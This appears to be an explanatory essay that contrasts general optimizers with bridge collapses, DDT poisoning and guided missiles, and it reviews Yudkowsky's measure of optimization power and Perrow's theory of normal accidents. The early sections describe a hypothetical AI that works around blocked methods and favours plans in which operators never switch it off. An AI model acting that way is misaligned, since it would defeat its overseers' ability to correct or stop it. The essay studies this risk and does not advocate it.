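# General optimizers compared with bridge collapses, chemical poisoning and guided missiles

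## Four ways a thing can cause harm, and the question they raise

In discussions of artificial intelligence, an optimization process is one that reliably moves part of the world into a small set of outcomes that would be unlikely without it. Natural selection and a person planning a journey are both examples. Some researchers think a powerful optimization process running on a computer could do a kind of damage that ordinary safety engineering does not cover. Four simple cases help show what this claim means.

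A crack grows through one of a road bridge's steel members over several winters, until the deck collapses under a lorry. If inspectors had found the crack in time, they could have closed the road or propped the deck from below, and the crack would not have grown faster in response. A repair can still go wrong, because props shift load onto other members, and one of those may be too weak. But the load shifts according to the stiffness of the steel, and nothing in the bridge directs it towards a collapse.

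A chemical can poison an ecosystem by leaking from a factory pipe into a lake, where it kills the insects, then the fish that eat them, then the birds. People may seal the pipe and dredge the mud too late, or find that the chemical has reached the groundwater by a route nobody was monitoring. The clean-up can take decades. But the chemical spreads through flow, diffusion and feeding in the same way whether or not anyone is trying to remove it.

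A heat-seeking missile locks on to an airliner instead of a military jet. When the airliner's pilot turns, the missile turns too, so in this case trying to prevent the harm changes the course of the thing that causes it. But the missile can respond in very few ways. It moves its fins to keep a hot spot in the centre of its view. Burning flares may draw it away, and if its motor fails, it has no other way to reach the aircraft.

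The last case is the general optimizer, a system that steers towards targets across many kinds of situation and can find means nobody listed for it. Such a system might work towards an outcome that people do not want, perhaps because its makers described their wishes badly. If its operators blocked one method, it could find another, much as a burglar who meets a locked door tries the window. The worry is that if its planning also took in the operators, it would favour plans in which nobody presses the off switch, because being switched off would get in the way of the outcome. People who have thought hard about this worry disagree over how far it holds.

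The four cases differ in what happens after someone intervenes. Intent, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists first among seven dimensions for describing AI catastrophes, does not separate them very well. Nobody meant the bridge to fall, the lake to die or the missile to strike an airliner, and a general optimizer can cause harm that nobody intended.

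### Some terms

A state space is the set of all the ways a thing could be. For a pack of 52 cards, it is every possible order of the cards, about 8 × 10^67 of them. A target is the set of outcomes a process moves things towards, whether or not anyone intended it. Someone who sorts the pack by suit, with each suit running from ace to king, has a target of 24 orders, one for each arrangement of the four suits. A patient child can produce one of these orders in five minutes, but shuffling will almost never produce one. There are ways to measure this difference, though they have their own difficulties.

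Feedback occurs when the results of a process affect what the process does next. A person who feels that the shower is too cold and turns the tap is using feedback. A disturbance is an outside change to a system while it is running. For example, somebody fills a kettle in the kitchen and the shower goes cold again, so the bather adjusts the tap again. Feedback on its own does not give a system a target. The crack in the bridge also involves feedback, because a longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip and so grows faster. But if a welder repairs the steel, nothing brings the crack back to where it was.

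The remaining distinction is between a thing that steers and a thing produced by steering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work is the source of much of this vocabulary, explains it in *Optimization* (2008) with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and only a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements would make a car of any kind. Even mixing up only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a Corolla without air conditioning. The designers therefore had to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. Faster and safer cars are possible, so the Corolla is optimized but not optimal. It does no searching of its own, so when it breaks down it does not look for another way to get its owner to work.

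Like the Corolla, the bridge is a product of optimizers, in this case its engineers, and not an optimizer itself. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in biology between natural selection and a cat, and the product can be far more complicated than the process. A cat's anatomy is immensely more intricate than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it. Some things are both products and optimizers. Yudkowsky calls human beings "optimized optimizers", and a guided missile is one too, in a small way, because engineers designed it and it then steers itself. So knowing that a great deal of design went into a machine reveals little about how it will behave when things go wrong.

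### Where the category comes from

The idea is somewhat older than the name. In September 2002, subscribers to an internet mailing list were discussing whether it made sense to call evolution intelligent. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, proposed a broader concept that covered both evolution and intelligence. He called it nonaccidental achievement, and defined it as development towards a goal state that appears with some regularity across different classes of physical system. Successful reproduction qualifies because it recurs across very different organisms and accounts for much of their complexity. The dynamics of stars have nothing comparable. Intelligent systems are then a special case, because they produce such achievements by using an internal model of parts of reality. By January 2004 he was describing intelligence as an optimization process much faster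 than natural selection, in a message that Metzger (2004) quotes and argues against in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*.

Yudkowsky describes the discovery in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). Around 2002, he saw evolution and intelligence as opposites. Evolution was blind and had to play everything out in reality, while intelligence could look ahead and simulate. A correspondent, Emil Gilliam, remarked that his picture of artificial intelligence looked suspiciously like his picture of human intelligence, but he dismissed the remark. He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, whose plot needed a process that was neither a mind nor evolution but still forced events towards a particular result.

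The story's device resembled the Outcome Pump, which Yudkowsky had described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A reader of that post, quinesie, summarizes the pump as resetting the universe repeatedly until the desired outcome occurs. The pump does not plan. It compares the result of each history with a specification and starts again if the two do not match, so people remember only a history in which the wish came true. In Yudkowsky's example, the user wants his mother out of a burning building. The pump takes no instructions in English, so he specifies her distance from the building's centre, and a reset becomes less likely the further away she gets. An explosion that hurls her body into the street satisfies that specification as well as a rescue does. Yudkowsky has since added a note to the post saying that the example is about how much information it takes to spell out what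 people value, not about an AI.

He says that adding the fictional device as a third case made him generalize. Natural selection keeps chance mutations that happen to help, a human brain models possible actions and their results, and the pump discards histories. These mechanisms have almost nothing in common, but each of them, in his words, "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". His memoir is more reliable on why the category mattered to him than on when he arrived at it. He warns that he no longer trusts his memory for the order of these events, or even for the year, and the message of September 2002 suggests that much of the idea was in place before it had a name.

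### Why he did not simply say "intelligence"

Yudkowsky's main reason was that the ordinary words suggest a person. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a goal is a mental thing, and that anyone who imagines a goal imagines an agent that wants something. It then sounds sensible to say that a very intelligent machine might be wise enough to choose better goals, or might notice that its goals were not what its programmers really meant. These remarks make no sense when applied to the Outcome Pump, because nothing in it could have second thoughts about the mother and the building. The point mattered to him personally because he had concluded that his own 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, and he was embarrassed to have taken six years to see it.

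Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a safe and very capable AI should aim at, keeps using "artificial intelligence" but says that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. One of the essay's examples is a system that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An optimization process pursues whichever outcomes fit the target that training happened to produce. Readers who picture a clever person inside the machine find the example absurd, because a clever person would know better. A wiki entry by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd, *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, justifies the phrase in the same way. It says that "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, and that a device with no feelings and nothing humanlike about it could still change the future drastically.

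Psychological surveys reviewed in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) give the complaint some support. Laypeople associate intelligence with being careful, self-confident, socially competent and less dishonest. The associations vary by culture, with Chinese respondents emphasising modesty and perseverance and African respondents social skill, but they are overwhelmingly favourable. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that people like intelligence and so assume that other likeable traits come with it. They show that specialists can make a similar connection by citing the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who took the lower crime rate among people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines might turn out more moral than humans. To avoid these associations, Muehlhauser and Helm used the term "machine superoptimizer", meaning something very capable of achieving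 its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. The term doesn't imply that the machine will be honest, or that a machine built to make paperclips will ever decide it has made enough.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues that the notion of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He considers it sufficient because a machine that steers events to a lethal result kills people whether or not philosophers call it intelligent, which seems right. He considers it necessary because a system with little power to steer the future cannot do much good or harm. The bridge and the lake give reason to doubt this. A crude program that controls a power grid or an arsenal could do enormous damage just by malfunctioning. The claim holds for harm caused by steering, but whether most harm from AI will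 be of that kind is a separate question.

The word "process" allows for steering that can be spread over many people and machines, with no single thing at the centre. One reader objected that a car-maker's results depend as much on the surrounding society as on the car-maker, who could build little more than a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of his two reasons for avoiding the plain word "optimizer", and that the other was natural selection. A nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of humans.

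### Kind or degree

The category of optimization processes may be too wide to be useful, since it includes tidal pools, engineers and an imaginary time machine. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* places all possible minds inside a larger space of optimization processes, with the earliest natural selection at the bottom. It also allows that a very powerful optimization process might not be recognizable as a mind, and suggests AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, as an example. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that his own mind was not an optimization process in this sense. He gave the simpler example of a program that switches the world between state A and state B forever, and argued that it cannot be maximizing the value of any state because it leaves each one as soon as it gets there. Another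 reader replied that the value could be assigned to the alternation itself. Roko answered that if values can attach to whole histories, then every agent maximizes something and the description is empty. Yudkowsky conceded that not all minds are good optimizers and that humans are "hacks", but he kept the general idea. The concession is sensible, but it doesn't settle where optimization begins.

The four cases raise the question of whether a general optimizer differs from a bridge, a chemical or a missile in kind or only in degree. In a 1984 passage quoted by Muehlhauser and Helm, Marvin Minsky seems to describe a sliding scale, on which we expose ourselves to more accidents as we leave our servants a greater range of methods. A missile has one method, a human burglar has many, and machines could fall anywhere in between. Comparisons from history and nature also blur the line. *Precedents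 for the Unprecedented* likens a superintelligence with the wrong aims to the European powers that divided up Africa, and to invasive species such as the rabbits of Australia. The virus that the Australian authorities released in 1950 killed the great majority of the rabbits, but the survivors bred a more resistant population. The rabbits had weakened the countermeasure without planning to, which makes a sharp boundary harder to draw. Still, one can argue that a system is different in kind once its plans include the people trying to stop it, since neither a missile nor a rabbit population represents its opponents' intentions at all.

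An engineer can often accept a weakness in a bridge that only a rare combination of storms and heavy lorries would expose. Rarity protects much less against a process that searches for such combinations. If advanced AI systems fail as bridges do, inspection, safety margins and backup systems should carry over with some adaptation. If they can fail as general optimizers, those methods may still be necessary, but safeguards would also have to work against a system that takes them into account when planning.

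## Harm without a target: collapsing bridges and poisoned ecosystems

The imagined bridge and lake were easy cases because nothing about them looked purposeful, but two real disasters are harder. In 1940, the motion of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge reinforced itself until the bridge collapsed. In the decades after the Second World War, the insecticide DDT became more concentrated as it passed from water into birds. Neither process was directed towards the damage it caused, though seeing why requires some mechanics and chemistry.

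### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its roadway hung from two main cables, and the central span was 2,800 feet long (853 metres) but only 39 feet wide (12 metres). The engineer Clark Eldridge wanted to stiffen the deck with open trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, one of the leading bridge designers of the time, replaced them in the design with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. According to the engineers' magazine STRUCTURE, the change cut the cost from $11 million to $6.4 million. It also made the deck light and very flexible, with a flat steel wall facing the wind.

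The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was already rising and falling in waves in May 1940, and the workmen finishing it chewed lemons to ward off seasickness. Engineers fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers and later tied the side spans down with cables. The state also hired F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor, to test models in a wind tunnel. His model twisted under some conditions, and he and his colleagues agreed that the same motion would destroy the real bridge. On 2 November he recommended either cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved plates to deflect the wind.

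*"Galloping Gertie" collapses November 7, 1940*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, puts the wind at 38 miles per hour at 7:30 that morning and 42 miles per hour two hours later. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was moving in its usual waves. At 10:03 it began to twist, and within four minutes its edges were rising in turn, tilting the roadway by up to 45 degrees. Each full twist took about five seconds. A 600-foot section fell at 11:02, and by 11:10 most of the central span was in the water. The only casualty was a dog in an abandoned car.

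Generations of physics students learned that resonance caused the collapse. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) traces that explanation to a newspaper article printed two days after the disaster. Resonance needs pushes timed to the motion, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. Wind passing a blunt object does produce regular pushes, because the object sheds vortices, or small whirlwinds, from alternate sides. But in a wind of 42 miles per hour the bridge would have shed about one vortex a second, while the deck was twisting once every five seconds, so the pushes were out of step with the motion.

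Engineers now mostly attribute the collapse to torsional flutter, in which the twisting deck creates vortices that twist it further. Green and Unruh's *Tacoma Bridge Failure* describes a model of this by the engineer Allan Larsen. As the deck swings through the level position, a vortex forms just behind its windward edge, on the side towards which that edge is moving. The low pressure in the vortex pulls the edge further in that direction. The vortex then drifts across the roadway. Once it passes the centre line, its pull turns the deck the other way, which strengthens the twisting if the deck is already turning that way and weakens it otherwise.

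In Larsen's model, vortices drift across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. In a wind of 18 metres per second, roughly the speed at the time of the collapse, a vortex would cross the 12-metre deck in 2.7 seconds, or about half of one twisting cycle. The deck reverses direction about when the vortex passes the centre line, so the vortex's pull adds energy to the twisting for nearly the whole crossing. In a wind of 8 metres per second, the crossing would take 6 seconds, longer than a full cycle, and the pull would on balance slow the deck down. Green and Unruh point out that the model fits the measurements near the critical wind speed but not in stronger winds, and they set out to correct it.

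Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the loop to one equation. If θ is the angle of the deck, then

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here b is the damping, the rate at which friction in the structure drains energy from the motion, ω is the natural frequency of the twist, and a measures how strongly the wind pushes along with the motion. The size of the swings changes as e^(kt), where k = (a − b)/2. In a light wind, a is smaller than b and any twist dies away. When the wind is strong enough for a to exceed b, even a tiny twist grows exponentially until something breaks.

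In *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2022), Song, Kim and colleagues simulated the wind and the whole deck together on a grid of 13.4 billion points. They started with a motionless bridge in an 18-metre-per-second wind. The up-and-down waves appeared first, then the twisting, both with wavelengths and frequencies close to those recorded. The twisting grew uncontrollably at 9 metres per second but not at 8, so the wind on the day of the collapse was about twice as fast as it needed to be to cause this.

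That result is puzzling because the bridge had already stood through storms of over 50 miles per hour that autumn without twisting. The official board of inquiry thought in 1941 that the twisting started because a band fastening the deck to the north cable slipped and left the two halves of the cable unequal. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) argues that the origin was purely structural. In its model, which has no wind, large enough up-and-down waves suddenly turn into twisting. Song and colleagues reply that in their simulation the twisting began to grow rapidly when the waves held about a hundredth of the energy that the structural theory requires, and that it grew even when they suppressed the waves entirely. They left out structural damping, which may have made the growth too fast. The evidence that flutter drove the collapse is strong, but what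 started the twisting that morning is still unsettled.

### Why amplifying is different from steering

At the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the force on the deck at each moment depended on how the deck was moving, and it pushed the deck further in whichever direction it was already turning. This feedback loop had no target, unlike a bather adjusting the shower tap to get back to a certain temperature. No term in the equation for the deck's motion represents a fallen bridge. The bridge fell because the swings grew beyond what its steel and concrete could bend.

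The bridge's response to disturbances also shows the difference. The wind dropped for a while during the hour of twisting, and the span steadied. When Song and colleagues removed the wind partway through their simulation, the twisting stopped growing at once. A process steering towards collapse would have had to continue by some other means, and the deck had none. Similarly, Larsen's simulations showed that replacing the solid girders with perforated ones raises the critical wind speed several times over, because perforated girders stop the vortices from forming. The energy that would have gone into twisting the deck stays in the wind.

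According to *Wind-Induced Instability Mechanism of Old Tacoma Narrows Bridge from Aerodynamic Work Perspective* (2022), bridge decks past the flutter threshold typically settle into limit cycles, which are oscillations of a steady size. If nudged, the deck returns to that size. This looks a little like having a target, but the deck does it only while the wind holds, and in only one way. The steady size is also not the collapse itself, which happens only if the structure is too weak to survive the oscillations.

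### DDT from water to birds

DDT came into wide use in the 1940s against mosquitoes, lice and flies. It was cheap and long-lasting, and it killed insects on contact. In *DDT Residues in an East Coast Estuary*, Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson (1967) measured DDT and its breakdown products in a large salt marsh on the south shore of Long Island, New York. The soil held more than 13 pounds per acre on average. The plankton contained 0.04 parts per million, and a ring-billed gull contained 75, almost 1,900 times as much. Birds had 10 to 100 times the concentrations found in fish.

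*Pesticide into Pest*, a Time magazine report on Long Island, has the same plankton figure and also gives values for the water and two sizes of fish. Together, the two sources provide a rough chain of values.

| Where | DDT (parts per million) | Multiple of the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.000003 | – |
| Plankton | 0.04 | about 13,000 |
| Small fish | 0.5 | about 12 |
| Larger fish | 2.0 | 4 |
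| Ring-billed gull | 75 | about 38 |

The gull had the highest concentration in the sample, so the last increase is larger than it would be for a typical bird. Still, the concentration rises at every level, and in the gull it is 25 million times that in the water.

Two ordinary processes produce this pattern, one driven by solubility and the other by digestion. DDT hardly dissolves in water but dissolves easily in fat, so it moves from the water into anything fatty, including plankton. Animals also take in DDT when they feed, and they burn most of what they eat but break down and excrete DDT slowly. A fish that eats ten grams of plankton for every gram it grows, and loses none of the DDT, will end up with ten times the plankton's concentration. Scientists have disagreed about how much each process contributes. Hamelink added DDT to experimental bodies of still water and found that the amount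 persisting in plants and animals depended on the concentration in the water, which suggests that direct exchange with the water accounted for much of the accumulation.

The concentrations in the Long Island animals were approaching those in animals dying of DDT poisoning, but lower doses could also harm birds. In many birds of prey and fish-eating birds, a breakdown product called DDE interferes with the supply of calcium to the developing eggshell. The females laid thin-shelled eggs that cracked when the parents sat on them. Populations of peregrines, ospreys and brown pelicans fell sharply, although many adults looked healthy. Chickens are hardly affected. The difference is physiological, and the people who sprayed the marshes did not know it existed.

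DDT also travelled a long way. Risebrough, Menzel and colleagues (1967), in *DDT Residues in Pacific Sea Birds*, found high concentrations in species that live on the open ocean. In 1969 Wurster, one of the Long Island team, wrote that residues last for years or decades and that water, air and animals carry them around the world. A lag between cause and harm could make the damage look almost stealthy. When American towns sprayed their elms to save them from Dutch elm disease, robins died at the time and again the following spring, before any further spraying. According to the National Academies, the robins had eaten earthworms containing 53 to 204 parts per million of DDT, from soil containing up to 18 parts per million.

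DDT reaches its highest concentrations in predators because a predator is a small amount of tissue that has processed a great deal of food. Nothing directs the chemical to the top of the food chain, and most of it never gets there. Cox estimated that one area of the Pacific held about 25 tonnes of DDT residues in the surface water and the drifting plankton and debris, compared with about 3 tonnes in the fish.

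People can also reduce the contamination by cutting off the supply. Cape May County in New Jersey put more than half a million pounds of DDT on its salt marshes between 1946 and 1966 and then stopped. Between 1967 and 1973, average residues in nine species fell by 84 to 99 per cent, according to *Organochlorine pesticide and polychlorinated biphenyl residues in selected fauna* (1977). Nearly every sample still contained DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, but DDT had not entered the marsh by a new route.

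### The part of the story that did respond

The insects, however, became resistant to DDT, and the countermeasure stopped working because people had used it. By 1947, about two years after DDT became widely available, houseflies had begun to survive it, as had bed bugs in a naval barracks at Pearl Harbor. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* reports that resistance has since appeared in more than 50 species of *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and that it contributed to the breakdown of the malaria eradication campaign of the 1960s.

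*Insecticide resistance and resistance mechanisms in bed bugs* stresses that resistance is an inherited change in a population. An individual insect does not acquire it by surviving a weak dose. *Mechanisms and Genetic Drivers of Resistance of Insect Pests to Insecticides* describes how resistance usually develops. A few insects carry a gene variant that happens to protect them. The variant often exists before the first spraying, but it can also arise from a new mutation. It may alter the part of the nerve cell that the poison attacks or help the insect break the poison down. Insects with the variant leave more offspring.

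Resistance to an insecticide can spread through a mosquito population in a few generations. Suppose that one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, that offspring resemble their parents exactly, and that spraying kills 99 per cent of the susceptible mosquitoes in each generation. About 1 per cent of the mosquitoes are resistant after one generation, about half after two, and about 99 per cent after three. If the spray kills only half of the susceptible mosquitoes, resistance takes 13 or 14 generations to reach one half. Real populations are less predictable, because insects from unsprayed places keep breeding with the survivors and offspring don't resemble their parents exactly. But in this model more thorough spraying makes the spray fail sooner, whereas dredging more mud from a poisoned lake removes more poison.

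DDT appears in both the passive and the adaptive part of this episode, as a hazard to the gulls and as the malaria campaign's countermeasure against mosquitoes. A molecule of DDT behaved in 1965 exactly as it had in 1945. Each mosquito was also passive in the relevant sense, since it either carried the protective variant or did not. The mosquito population adapted over generations through natural selection, a slow general optimizer with no foresight. As with the rabbits of Australia, nothing in this process represented the people doing the spraying or their intentions.

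The adaptation was still hard to contain. One change in the nerve cell, known as *kdr*, protects against both DDT and the pyrethroids, the insecticides now common on bed nets, so mosquitoes can be resistant to DDT in countries that have never used it. Genetic work on old museum specimens suggests that resistance has also evolved in more than one way. *Genomic diversity of the African malaria vector Anopheles funestus* reports that this species showed signs of DDT resistance in the late 1950s, yet specimens from the 1960s lack both of the mutations associated with its resistance today. Some insects avoid treated surfaces altogether. *Insights into garlic (Allium Sativum)'s nutrigenomics-associated fly-repellent potency in cattle* estimates that resistance to each new class of insecticide has taken between 2 and 20 years to appear.

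### What ordinary safety engineering takes for granted

Engineers who design against hazards like wind begin by estimating the load. Weather records give a fair estimate of the strongest wind to expect in a century, and the wind does not grow stronger when somebody builds a stronger bridge. The engineers then add a safety margin. A steel hanger that will carry 10 tonnes might be made to hold 30, to allow for flawed steel, heavy lorries and calculation errors. This method works very well when the designers have identified the right load.

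The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was designed for winds of 120 miles per hour, according to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, but it collapsed at 42. Steady wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the bridge was bearing only about an eighth of the pressure it was meant to withstand. The board of inquiry, quoted in the same article, found that the bridge was well designed to resist all the static forces engineers usually considered, and that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. Similarly, the concentration of DDT in the water near the marshes counted as safe, and for someone drinking the water it probably was. Both cases had a generous safety margin, but on the wrong quantity. That is a serious failure, but an error in the analysis fully explains it, and better analysis can correct it.

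The other main method is to place several barriers between a hazard and the harm. Suppose that a chemical tank has an automatic valve to stop it overfilling and a separate alarm that brings an operator, and that each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If the tank needs protecting ten times a year, both barriers will fail together about once in 100,000 years. Much of industrial safety relies on multiplying failure probabilities this way, so that two mediocre devices together provide excellent protection.

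The weak point is the assumption that the two failures are independent. The first 1/1,000 should be multiplied by the chance that the alarm fails given that the valve has already failed. Both may use the same level sensor or power supply. If one valve failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the alarm, the joint probability becomes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the independent figure. If one valve failure in ten has such a cause, the joint probability is a hundred times the independent figure. Safety engineers use different makes of equipment, separate cables and separate maintenance crews to make it less likely that one cause will disable both.

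The attempts to steady the Tacoma bridge include an example of each kind. According to Engineers Ireland's *A cautionary tale*, workers broke the seals of the hydraulic buffers while sandblasting the steel before painting it. That failure was independent, since the painting had nothing to do with the wind. (The state's history says only that the buffers made no noticeable difference.) But on 1 November a tie-down cable was snapped by the same conditions that made it necessary, a high wind and a heaving deck.

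Safety engineering also relies on lessons from one failure applying to the next. The bridge that replaced the collapsed Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the roadway to let the wind through, and it still carries traffic. According to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, the United States now requires wind-tunnel tests for every bridge built with federal money. People can forget such lessons. Wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, the last in 1889, but by the 1930s designers blamed those failures on traffic and poor workmanship. The old lesson was still correct when engineers relearned it, because air flows around a girder as it did in 1889. A lesson about which insecticide kills houseflies, by contrast, may be out of date within a few years because the flies evolve resistance.

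### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies, barriers can be expected to lose their independence. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and named the idea in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then in his book *Normal Accidents*. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is built, not because they happen often.

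Perrow sorts systems by two properties. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for stopping or improvising. Perrow's examples show that a system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, because if one part gives way the others soon follow, but its failures are fairly easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill someone else can take the class. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults can combine in ways the operators don't understand and the failure can progress before they work out what is happening.

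At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped early one morning. Emergency pumps started, but the valves on both emergency lines were shut, probably because a crew had left them that way after a test two days before. The plant had two lines in case one failed, but the same oversight had probably disabled both. Pressure in the reactor then rose, and a relief valve opened to release it and stuck open. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and cooling water was pouring out through the open valve. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water to the reactor, and part of the core melted.

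The accident can be explained without sabotage, although it sounds like sabotage when told in order, because each barrier failed just when it was needed and the instruments gave misleading readings to the people who could have helped. Reactors run for many hours and small faults are common, but nobody writes about the nights when those faults don't coincide. A shared maintenance routine and a badly chosen lamp were enough to make the combined failure far more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest.

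Perrow warned that the usual remedy, adding safeguards, may create new kinds of accident while preventing old ones, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the explosion. Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organizations think he overstates the case. Aircraft carrier crews, for example, run complex and fast-moving operations with few serious accidents by training constantly and letting junior staff halt the work. Air traffic control also became less prone to such accidents as its designers simplified it and built in more slack. The two sides disagree about how far good management can compensate for a bad structure, but on either view barriers can fail together with no optimizer in the system. A cluster of failed safeguards is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that something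 was working against them.

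## What counts as optimization: improbable results and recovery from disturbance

Nobody was working against the safeguards at Three Mile Island, but answering such questions in general requires a test for whether a process is steering towards its result. Researchers have not agreed on one. The research group Dovetail writes in *Defining optimization* that people tend to think they know optimization when they see it, but that an exact definition has been hard to find. Of the two best-known proposals, Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, from 2008, depends on how unlikely the result was, while Alex Flint's definition, from 2020, depends on whether the process returns to its course when something disturbs it. Both are surprisingly hard to apply to a heap of rubble.

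### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky described his measure briefly in *Optimization* and more fully six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which is a ranking of those outcomes from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, divides by the total number, and takes a logarithm:

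optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. A process that reaches the best of 1,048,576 outcomes scores 20 bits, because 1,048,576 is 2^20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. A pack of cards sorted by suit, with each suit running from ace to king, scores about 221 bits, because only 24 of its roughly 8 × 10^67 possible orders are sorted that way.

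The ranking can contain ties. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) ranks the outcomes of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two. One head scores about 0.2 bits, and no heads score zero. To measure a change, Altair subtracts the starting state's score from the final state's, so a change for the worse has a negative score.

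A real bridge contains too many atoms to count, but a toy bridge will do. Suppose that it has 100 steel members and that each can be in any of 1,000 positions, some of them in the air between the banks and some on the riverbed. If two members can share a position, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, arrangements. Suppose also that a million of these would carry a lorry across the river. If the ranking depends only on whether lorries can cross, the standing bridge scores

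−log₂ (10^6 ÷ 10^300) ≈ 977 bits

After the bridge collapses, every possible arrangement is at least as good as the heap in the river, so the heap scores zero. By Altair's subtraction, the collapse scores −977 bits. This fits the ordinary view that a bridge is an optimized object and its rubble is not. A rolled steel girder at the bottom of the river is still evidence of engineers, though. Yudkowsky similarly points out that someone who found alien cables made of an excellent superconductor could infer, without knowing what the electricity was for, that something had optimized them.

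### Rankings invented after the event

The heap's score of zero depends on the choice of ranking. Suppose that somebody, after seeing the wreckage, ranks that exact heap first and ties every other arrangement below it. Only one arrangement in 10^300 is now good enough, so the heap scores about 997 bits, 20 more than the bridge did. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the comments on *Optimization*, writing that one might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences unless there is some limit on which preferences one may consider. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

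Yudkowsky replied that it makes sense to attribute a preference only when doing so helps to predict outcomes, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. The ranking that favours the heap fails this test. Nobody could have written it down before the collapse, and it doesn't help to predict how the next bridge will fall, because that bridge will leave a different heap. Knowing that engineers want lorries to cross a river, however, helps to predict a good deal about a bridge they have not yet designed. Yudkowsky also observed that most things people call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them, and that members of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences. So there is usually some evidence about a preference before the outcome.

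He gives the same answer in terms of message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of the statement. In the toy example, specifying where all the steel is takes 997 bits. For the standing bridge, the sentence "Lorries can cross." takes 144 bits (18 characters at 8 bits each) and narrows the possibilities to a million arrangements. Another 20 bits pick out the right one, for a total of 164. (This ignores what the recipient must already know about lorries.) For the heap, the supposed goal would be the exact position of every piece, which itself takes 997 bits to describe, so mentioning a goal saves nothing.

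This is a good answer to Hanson's objection. Altair accepts that his own framework faces the same difficulty, since one can always declare whatever a system did to be the target, and he too thinks it can be solved. But the answer implies that a score of 997 bits is meaningful only to the extent that there are good independent reasons for choosing the ranking.

Even with a sensible ranking, an unlikely result is not always evidence of an optimizer. It depends on how probable the result is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of a 10-bit result, which would arise by chance once in 1,024 attempts. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer being there. Similarly, three safeguards failing on the same night may not be evidence of sabotage,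 because a capable saboteur might have been expected to do something quite different.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Describing a system by its goals becomes useful when people can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could be fairly sure of losing without knowing a single move in advance. With a billiards table, by contrast, one normally has to follow each collision to work out where the balls will stop.

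The condition makes the answer depend on the observer, as Yudkowsky recognizes. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as a set of moving parts would not need to mention the human's goals. That is awkward if the aim is to identify a dangerous kind of machine, because whether a machine will find a way around a locked door should not depend on how well somebody understands its circuits.

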